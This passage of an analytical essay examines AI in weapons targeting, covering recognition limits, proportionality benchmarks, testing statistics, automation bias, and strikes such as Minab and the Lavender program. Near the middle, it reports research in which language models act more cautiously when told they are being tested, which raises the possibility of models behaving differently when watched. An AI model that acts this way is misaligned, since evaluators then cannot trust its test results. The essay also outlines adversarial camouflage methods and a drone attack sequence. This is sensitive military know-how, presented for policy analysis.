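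Evidence from combat is mostly about the range at which recognition software works. On Ukrainian drones, that range is now about one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Manufacturers' claims are hard to check. Russia's Lancet-3 drone was advertised as able to identify and attack targets autonomously. Outsiders could not verify this, and one analyst later suggested that the Russians had switched the AI guidance off, Breaking Defense reported.

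Even perfect recognition would not prevent attacks based on bad information. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed nearly 200 civilians and appears to have resulted from faulty historical data. Military Times reported that sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Software that examined the site before the strike might have detected signs of children, but only if its designers had built it to check the target it was given.

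### Judging a person's status

Most people whom the law protects wear nothing that marks them as protected. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) therefore proposes that autonomous weapons use video or infrared images to detect injuries and other signs of a person's condition. The software would have to tell a wounded soldier on the ground from a soldier lying in ambush, whom the law does not protect.

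*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes such problems as ranging "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". It shows an ordinary image detector finding the protective markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. But a red cross has a fixed shape and colour, unlike a surrendering soldier. No public test appears to show how often software would mistake wounded, surrendering or civilian people for fighters in combat.

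The nearest recent evidence comes from a simulated drone attack in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026), in which three small general-purpose models commanded the defenders. The models received a picture of each approaching object, which could be a hostile drone, a civilian drone or a bird. In 240 games they sent a defender after a bird at most once, but each model repeatedly sent defenders after civilian drones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times in 80 games. About 30 civilian drones would be expected in that many games, so the count must include repeated orders against the same drone.

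The simulation was deliberately crude, and newer models would probably do better. Still, the models had almost no trouble telling harmless objects from hostile ones when their shapes differed, but a great deal of trouble when they looked alike. Telling fighters from civilians is closer to the harder case, because they can look the same.

### Weighing proportionality

Language models answer questions about the law of war reasonably well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics, and their average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. One question describes a target whose destruction will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so the question does not test whether a model can judge if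 15 casualties are excessive, as a commander would have to.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that decision. It gave nine models 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and checked whether the models' proposed plans were legal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law most often, in 92% of cases, while a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, complied in 31%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total.

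Military lawyers wrote the checklists for scoring the plans, but three of the nine language models being tested applied them. When Li and colleagues compared automated judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, these three disagreed with the experts in 7% to 15% of cases. This disagreement is about as large as Claude's 8% violation rate, so the best model's exact figure is uncertain, but the disagreement is much too small to explain the gap between 92% and 31%.

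The poor results of the small models matter because a drone has room for only a small computer. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to make it run faster cut its compliance to 7.5%, and the compressed model still took about 17 seconds to produce a decision on a gaming laptop. Models that could reason step by step complied more often when they did so before answering, by about four percentage points on average.

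Older models did worse when they had to make a series of decisions. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 acted for the countries involved. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama ordered an average of 3.5 strikes on them per simulation and Gemini 0.9. The civilian casualties expected from the models' strikes also rose as the crises went on. Much stronger models have come out since, so these rates are out of date, but they show that the number of strikes on civilian targets can depend heavily on which model an army buys.

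### How many of the people it flags would be lawful targets

The share of a weapon's victims who would be civilians depends both on its software's error rates and on how common lawful targets are where an army uses it. In the invented example below, an army uses the same software to observe 10,000 people in a town and 10,000 near a front line. In both places, the software flags 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

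| | Town | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| People observed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lawful targets among them | 100 | 3,000 |
| Lawful targets flagged | 95 | 2,850 |
| Other people flagged | 198 | 140 |
| Total flagged | 293 | 2,990 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 68% | 5% |

In a town with 100 lawful targets and 9,900 other people, software that finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 95 lawful targets and 198 other people. About two out of three people flagged would therefore not be lawful targets. In general, if *p* is the proportion of people who are lawful targets, *s* the proportion of them that the software finds and *f* the proportion of others that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

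A commander might reasonably accept this software at the front but should clearly reject it in the town. The share of wrong flags in the town would fall to 5% only if the software wrongly flagged no more than 5 of the 9,900 people, or about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 50. Engineers can reduce wrong flags by requiring a higher confidence score for each flag, but the software will then miss more lawful targets.

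The front-line result is better mainly because there are more lawful targets at the front. The number of people wrongly flagged falls only from 198 to 140. The real error rate there is also probably higher than 2%, because many of the people near a front who are not lawful targets are wounded or surrendering soldiers, who look much more like fighters than shopkeepers do. If the software wrongly flagged 20% of everyone there who is not a lawful target, a third of its flags at the front would be wrong.

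### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow rules that programmers wrote, so engineers can trace why an input produced a given response. Image-recognition software learns from examples, and nobody can reliably predict how it will behave in conditions its training data did not cover. It may also learn shortcuts. If most tanks in the training pictures stand in muddy fields, the software may rely partly on the mud to recognise them and do badly in a desert.

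Battlefields are full of unfamiliar conditions, such as smoke, dust and damaged vehicles. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) examines CLIP, a model trained on a huge variety of captioned pictures. Earlier studies found that CLIP handles some kinds of change better than older software does, but still performs much worse on pictures altered to mislead it. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but a vehicle's radar image changes as the vehicle turns, and an enemy can jam the signal. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, lists both problems among those a robust system must withstand.

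Language models also do worse when information is missing or contradictory. Li and colleagues scored the tactical quality of plans from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with complete reports, 0.74 with 40% of the sentences deleted, and 0.52 with 60% deleted. With 40% of the facts replaced by conflicting ones, it scored only 0.48. The models often followed one report and ignored the contradiction, when a careful officer would have asked for more information or waited.

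An enemy will try to cause such failures on purpose. Some methods, such as inflatable tanks, are old, but others work only against software. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a method for designing camouflage that hides a vehicle from a detector. The attackers train a program to predict how strongly the detector will react to a vehicle with a given pattern, then search for the pattern with the weakest predicted reaction.

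*VFACamou* (2026) applies a similar idea to hiding soldiers from drones. Earlier camouflage patterns became less effective as the drone changed height and angle. People could also spot them easily, so a soldier hidden from a drone might be an easy target for a sniper. Conversely, according to CSIS, recognition software in Ukraine can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye.

Hiding soldiers from a weapon only makes it miss, but deceiving it can also endanger civilians. If an enemy parks a decoy tank beside a row of houses, a weapon that attacks the decoy may kill the people inside.

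### When every copy makes the same mistake

Drones running the same software might all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers probably would not, because they differ in eyesight, experience and nerve. Suppose a hundred drones each meet an ambulance of an unfamiliar type, and there is a 1% chance that the software mistakes this type for a military vehicle. If the drones' errors were independent, an average of one drone would attack, and there would be almost no chance of ten attacks. If the drones all behave identically, there is a 99% chance that none of them attacks and a 1% chance that all hundred do. The average is one attack in both cases, but only the second carries a substantial risk of many attacks at once.

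Adding more drones to check one another's work does little good if they all run the same model, because an enemy who finds a pattern that fools one drone may be able to use it against the rest. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes camouflage designed to fool a vehicle detector, which still worked when the camouflaged vehicles were pasted into pictures of other places of the same kind. This part of the study used edited pictures, so it does not show how well the camouflage would work on a moving truck.

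Soldiers can share errors too, when they all rely on the same wrong map or intelligence. When drones run identical software, engineers can correct a mistake in all of them with a single update, but that helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the drones have repeated it many times.

### How many tests it takes

A weapon that never selects the wrong target in 300 test encounters may still have a true error rate well above zero, because a weapon that rarely fails will often pass a short test. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5% as an upper limit with 95% confidence. For small rates, this limit is about 3/*n*, so after 300 trials without a failure, testers can say only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 100.

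Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with a single failure. In the invented town, where the software could wrongly flag at most 1 person in 2,000, testers would need about 6,000 encounters with people who are not lawful targets, with no mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative of how armies will use the weapon. Thirty thousand frames from a few videos of one street provide little more evidence than a few trials. Testing the weapon in 30,000 encounters in summer daylight does not show how it will behave in snow, and an army that wanted the same assurance for ten different combinations of weather and terrain would need 300,000 encounters. Simulation can supply that many cheaply, but the reliability of the results depends on how closely the simulator resembles a real battlefield.

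An enemy, unlike bad weather, can deliberately exploit a weapon's weaknesses, so trials that represented conditions before a war may not represent conditions during it. A weapon might misidentify a vehicle only when netting covers it in one unusual way, which happens in 1 of every 50,000 encounters before the war. That weapon would have a better than even chance of getting through 30,000 representative trials without a failure. If the enemy then discovered the weakness and covered half its vehicles that way, the weapon would misidentify that half.

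CSIS reports that recognition models in Ukraine need continuous updates with real data to stay accurate as the Russians change their methods of evasion. But a retrained model may make new mistakes, so strictly speaking, trials of the earlier version don't establish the new one's reliability. Testers can quickly run the new version through the old recordings, but these won't include methods of evasion the enemy has yet to use. It would help to have a separate team try to fool each version before soldiers use it.

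Testers also need to know why a weapon failed. Engineers currently look for patterns in the errors by hand, which is slow, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes using a model that handles both pictures and text to group and label the errors. This method found faults deliberately added to a set of non-military pictures, but that does not show it would find unknown faults in a weapon.

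### Guessing, wording and being tested

Frontier models have other weaknesses that would matter in selecting targets, a role for which Anthropic says Claude is not ready. One is that they often guess when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all its responses that were not correct, including those in which it declined to answer.

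The rate varies widely between models and can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and the next. The best versions of Google's Gemini 4 now guess wrongly on 4% of the questions they cannot answer correctly, though this figure is not strictly comparable with the September ones because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy.

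The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines to answer 8, its hallucination rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, but it is wrong on only 12% of all questions. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it often declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. For a weapon, the equivalent of declining to answer would be to hold fire or ask a person, whereas a model that guesses when it is unsure might attack.

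Small changes in wording can also alter a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the instructions began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models gave lower ratings with that sentence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

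The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' answers. Without it, that factor was the chance of winning for 17 of the 20 models. With it, the factor was civilian casualties for 12. This was mainly because the chance of winning had less effect, and there was no clear sign that civilian casualties had more effect across the models as a group.

If being told about a test makes a model more cautious, recognising one might do the same. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models could sometimes tell tests from real use. A model that behaved well in trials could therefore behave worse in combat, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Chupilkin does not take the results as evidence of deception, but they do suggest that testers should hide the purpose of some trials and compare the results with those of open ones.

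None of these studies tested a weapon. The questions from Artificial Analysis do not cover military subjects, Chupilkin asked about starting a war, not about whom to attack in one, and Li and colleagues gave their models written reports, not live video. Artificial Analysis also has a robotics test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with a score of 79, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). This test is closer to what a drone would need, but it does not test targeting. The results of all these studies are a good reason to demand evidence before letting a frontier model select targets, but they cannot show how often it would select the wrong one.

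Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that armies should test a targeting model together with its data, its operators, the command structure and the pace at which they all work. A model that does well when tested alone may do badly when it has to process thousands of targets a day from sources of uneven quality.

### Whether a machine only has to be better than a person

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that people make mistakes too, so a machine should only have to make fewer than the person it would replace. If soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shot at 3 of every 1,000 cars and a machine wrongly shot at 1, requiring soldiers to decide would lead to more civilian deaths. Harvard's Belfer Center considers it plausible that AI will reduce mistaken identifications, and describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians nearby. Some of that benefit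 is available without autonomous weapons, because the same detection could warn a person firing an ordinary missile.

The standard is hard to apply because data on human error are also poor. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American deaths in action in the 1991 Gulf War, which shows that trained people misidentify targets, but a share of deaths doesn't measure how often crews were wrong when they fired. Shoker and Dorsey describe the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties as poor and contested. The Australian Army Research Centre has found no evidence yet that soldiers make fewer errors when recognition software labels what they see on a screen.

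Self-driving cars show how misleading such comparisons can be. According to Cummings (2026), half of the crashes involving them are ones in which another vehicle hits them from behind, often after the car has braked for an obstacle that does not exist. For human drivers the figure is about 30%. This is reasonable evidence of a particular fault, but not that the cars crash more often, because a car that avoided most other kinds of accident would also have a high share of rear-end crashes. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), which gives the same paper's key points, calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons but favours rigorous testing of AI-enabled weapons over outright bans.

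The best comparison would show the same recorded scenes to experienced crews and to the machine, under the same time limits. It would need many scenes, and even 1,000 could be too few. If the machine wrongly marked civilians as targets in 2 of 1,000 scenes and the crews did so in 5 others, the machine would seem to make fewer than half as many of these errors. But if the two were equally reliable, a result at least this favourable to the machine would occur about 23% of the time, the same chance as getting two heads or fewer in seven tosses of a fair coin.

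A lower error rate would not guarantee fewer deaths, because an army with faster weapons may attack more often. If crews carry out 100 attacks and are wrong in 5% of them, they make 5 mistakes, while a machine that carries out 1,000 attacks and is wrong in 2% makes 20. The concern is realistic because, according to Shoker and Dorsey, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war on Iran, with AI helping to generate and prioritise them. The extra attacks might save lives overall if they shorten a war, but an error rate does not measure that.

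Requiring a machine to select targets at least as reliably as people do is a sensible minimum if testers apply it separately to each setting and kind of target. A good average could hide the failures of a weapon that is excellent against tanks in open country but terrible at recognising surrender, or of one that a cheap piece of netting can defeat. Testers should compare the machine with a careful, well-equipped crew, since an army could use such a crew instead. A machine might already meet this standard against missiles at sea, where people are too slow and civilians are rarely present, but there is no public evidence that any machine meets it when selecting people on land.

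## Whether human approval of targets adds judgment

Requiring a person to approve each target guards against a machine's mistakes only if that person sometimes rejects a bad target. If an officer approves everything the software proposes, the same people die as if the software had fired by itself.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is to disregard a machine that is right, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988.

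Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to examine an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely obscured. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

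People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them easier to mislead than no introduction.

Changing an answer was sometimes correct, because about half the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how often a trained operator would approve a wrong target.

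Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These rates include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2% using a statistical model.

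The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill. The researchers suggest that military education explains the gap, which is plausible but unproven. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, and no commander was waiting for their answers.

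Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 44.4% figure is doubtful because it seems to count cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them, although they rejected no advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which is nearly all of them.

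The paper also cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. This finding is more troubling for a rule that requires human approval. If 1 proposed target in 200 is wrong and a reviewer checks 100 a day, the reviewer will see a wrong one about every two days and will find no error in the rest. More accurate software would make wrong targets rarer, but it would probably also make the reviewer less alert to them.

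### The Patriot shootdowns

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied warplanes over Iraq in 2003, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and the army's habit of defaulting to automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to a launch.

In the first case, the computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly planes. The crew saw a symbol on a screen and, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were free to hold fire, but if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have got them killed.

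When the F/A-18 was shot down ten days later, the human role was less like a decision to fire. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that a commander responded to an apparent ballistic missile by ordering the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order. The commander could have chosen not to ready the launchers but did not realise that this was the last chance to stop the attack.

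The crews' share of the blame is disputed. American officials have blamed operator error, and the British summary criticised the crews' training for concentrating on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. But asking a crew to confirm a target adds very little judgment when their main evidence is the computer's own mistake.

### Lavender in Gaza

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, that the Israeli army had used software of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants to be killed. Lavender was a decision-support system, and a person authorised each strike. But Abraham's sources said that early in the war officers had general permission to adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen somebody or looking at the raw intelligence.

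Longreads (2024) quoted a passage in which one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, but it would miss a militant's male cousin or a man who shared the militant's name.

The Israeli military denied this, saying in a statement quoted by The Conversation that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that Israeli commanders required. But an Israeli intelligence official told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

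Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and asks what checking took place after the machine identified a target. The military described what its analysts must do, while Abraham's source described what he or she actually did, and busy officers can ignore a good rule. Records of how long each review took and how many names officers rejected would largely settle the matter, but none are public.

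The level of confidence commanders require matters even if the reviews were longer than 20 seconds. If commanders accept a lower level to get more names, they have already decided to attack more people wrongly, and a reviewer who sees one name at a time may have no way of noticing.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Pentagon investigators concluded that the missiles were American, though as of June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm.

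The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to a location that people have chosen, so the attack did not use an autonomous weapon. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American officials said AI was used earlier, when Palantir's decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, described its display as "Google Earth for war". Dots on a map show what is at each place and whether it is friend or foe.

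The information on the school was years out of date. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The building had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a military site. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a public website with dozens of photographs of the children.

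American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven's help, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. This is a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning as reassurance, and neither aircraft experiment measured it.

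No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) also reported that Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. The cut followed the Pentagon's 2025 decision to end a wider programme that had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

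Senior officials could have held back the target in the Minab school strike. Three sources told CNN that these officials had disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Public accounts do not show who approved the strike, how long that person spent on it or whether the warnings reached them.

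Accounts also differ on how much AI contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. These accounts could all be true if people let the database go out of date, the software repeated what was in it, and other people trusted the result. The Pentagon could clarify the sequence by publishing its inquiry. The findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

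### Claude's reported role

The strike took place a day after Hegseth announced that he was blacklisting Anthropic, while the Pentagon was still using Claude. No public evidence connects Claude to the choice of the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets.

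Amodei said that the strike had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, whether or not the military had used Claude, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA quoted him. He is right about the restriction, which covers only weapons that leave people out of the decision. But if a human did make the final call, the missiles hit a school even though the strike met the condition Anthropic had fought for, which makes it harder to rely on that restriction to protect civilians.

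### How long each reviewer has

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts share them. The reviewers have 10 × 8 × 60 = 4,800 minutes in total, or 4.8 minutes per target, assuming no breaks, meetings or second opinions. If two people must check every target, each reviewer has 2.4 minutes per target.

In 4.8 minutes, a reviewer can read a summary and look at a picture. Finding a recent satellite image, checking who uses the building and estimating the harm to people nearby would take much longer. If that work took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets a day would need 500 hours of review, or 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one reviewer could approve 1,440 targets in a shift.

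Reviewers could instead concentrate on the difficult cases. If they spent one minute on each of 900 easy targets, they would have 39 minutes for each of the other 100. This makes sense when the targets are warships or missile launchers in open country. But somebody has to decide which targets are easy, and the school in Minab might well have been classed as easy, because the database had listed it as a military site for years.

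### What makes an approval a real decision

More time helps reviewers little if they see only the data the software used. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers with separate, recent evidence might catch 40 of them. Reviewers who see only the faulty database entry the software relied on might catch 5, and an extra hour would hardly change that. A second source is most useful when it is independent of the first, as the school's website was of the Pentagon's database.

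Training also matters, and it should include the record of the particular system. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The comparable civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging, but it also means that a false or outdated claim about testing could mislead well-trained officers. They need to know how often the system has been wrong about the kind of target they are judging, in the conditions they face.

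Reviewers also have to be able to reject a target without harming their careers, and rejecting should be as easy as approving. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can already be automated to the point where an operator approves a target and the system completes the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved and passed on targets using a phone or tablet. If approving takes one tap while refusing means writing a justification to an impatient commander, tired reviewers will tend to approve.

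Rejecting a single target may not be enough. A reviewer who finds a school listed as a barracks has reason to doubt every old entry from the same source, and should be able to suspend them all. The Pentagon has no rule requiring even a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus.

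An army needs a record of which targets its reviewers reject and why. If they reject none of 1,000 proposals, either the software is excellent or nobody is really checking. Supervisors could tell which by planting targets they know to be false, as airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. A reviewer who catches 6 of 20 planted targets is probably missing most of the real errors too. A rejection quota would be a bad substitute, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting targets at random.

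### Better approval or tighter limits

Some people conclude that armies should make approval more demanding. Human Rights Watch responded to the Minab findings by calling for reform in the US military, and said that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions (*Iran* (2026)). Kahn and colleagues are fairly optimistic that training can reduce automation bias. Software could help too. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Decoder describes a proposal for automated checks against public services such as Google Maps, which would send anomalies to a person. These checks might have caught the school, but staff who had expected Maven to notice old data could easily come to rely on the new checks in the same way.

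Others conclude that requiring a human to click to approve a target gives false comfort, and that limits on the weapon matter more. This view has support on both sides of the treaty debate, since the United States puts little value on reflexive approval and the ICRC does not rely on supervision alone. False comfort can lead to more attacks on wrong targets. If reviewers catch 5 of 50 wrong targets, they prevent five bad attacks. But if commanders double the number of proposals because they trust the reviewers to catch mistakes, there will be 100 wrong targets, and reviewers who still catch one in ten will let 90 through. Without review, 50 would have gotten through.

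The Patriot cases favour the second view. Narrower criteria for what the computer could classify as a missile would probably have done more to protect the airmen than another confirmation from a crew looking at the same symbol. The other two cases do not favour it, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the ordinary bombs that Israel dropped or the Tomahawks that hit the school. In those cases, most of the protection had to come from the people who compiled and checked the target lists and the commanders who decided how many targets to attack.

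Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm rose after the American military introduced early AI targeting in Somalia, with no evidence that the technology reduced it. AI may not have caused the rise, since more strikes or looser rules for approving them could also have caused it.

A limit on pace would combine the two approaches. If a proper review takes half an hour, ten reviewers can handle 160 targets a day, and a commander who wants to attack more would have to find more reviewers. Some lawful targets would escape in the meantime, which is a serious drawback in the opening hours of a war. Delay is easier to justify for a building that has stood in the same place for years than for a missile launcher that is about to move.

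## Whether combat leaves time and signal for a human decision

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that war will force armies to let machines choose targets, because jamming cuts drones off from their operators, armies can build more drones than they have people to fly, and some attacks are too fast for people. A half-hour review is no use against a missile that will arrive in forty seconds. The war in Ukraine is the best available test of this claim, because both sides face all three pressures. So far it has given much stronger evidence that drones need to steer themselves than that they need to choose their own targets.

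### Jamming and the last kilometre

A jammer drowns out a drone's radio signals with stronger ones on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the video and the drone stops receiving commands. Russian units use portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Delays of two to three seconds make it hard to hit a moving target, because a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

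Terminal guidance gets around these problems by letting the drone fly the last stretch itself. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, an attack goes like this:

1. The pilot enters a code to activate the targeting function, then flies the drone towards the front by radio, watching live video with an enlarged picture in one corner.
2. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode. The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area.
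3. The pilot searches for a target and confirms by eye what it is.
4. The pilot locks on, and the software takes over the flying.
5. The drone dives at the target. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge it towards a weaker part of the vehicle.

A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target's movement, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

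As in Operation Spiderweb, a person decides to fire but may be unable to cancel the attack once the link fails. A drone that locks on from one kilometre away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to arrive, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS analysis, reported in 2025 that drones hit their targets about 10 to 20% of the time without this guidance and about 70 to 80% with it, so an army could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures draw on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not on trials in which similar pilots attacked the same targets with and without guidance. Units may have saved their guided drones for easier shots, which would make the gain look larger than it is. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50% of the time by hand, so guidance would only roughly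 double their rate.

Newer figures are similar but no better documented. In June, Defense One (2026) reported The Fourth Law's claim that its TFL-1 module makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of its total, and Bondar estimated that it wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense. All these hit rates are for drones whose targets a person had chosen. They are good evidence for semi-autonomous weapons, but they do not show what an army would gain by letting drones choose their own targets.

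### When the link fails before anyone sees the target

A jammer with a range of 300 metres does not stop a pilot from choosing a tank a kilometre away. Jamming creates a need for a machine to choose the target only if it cuts the link before anyone has seen the target, and even then there are alternatives.

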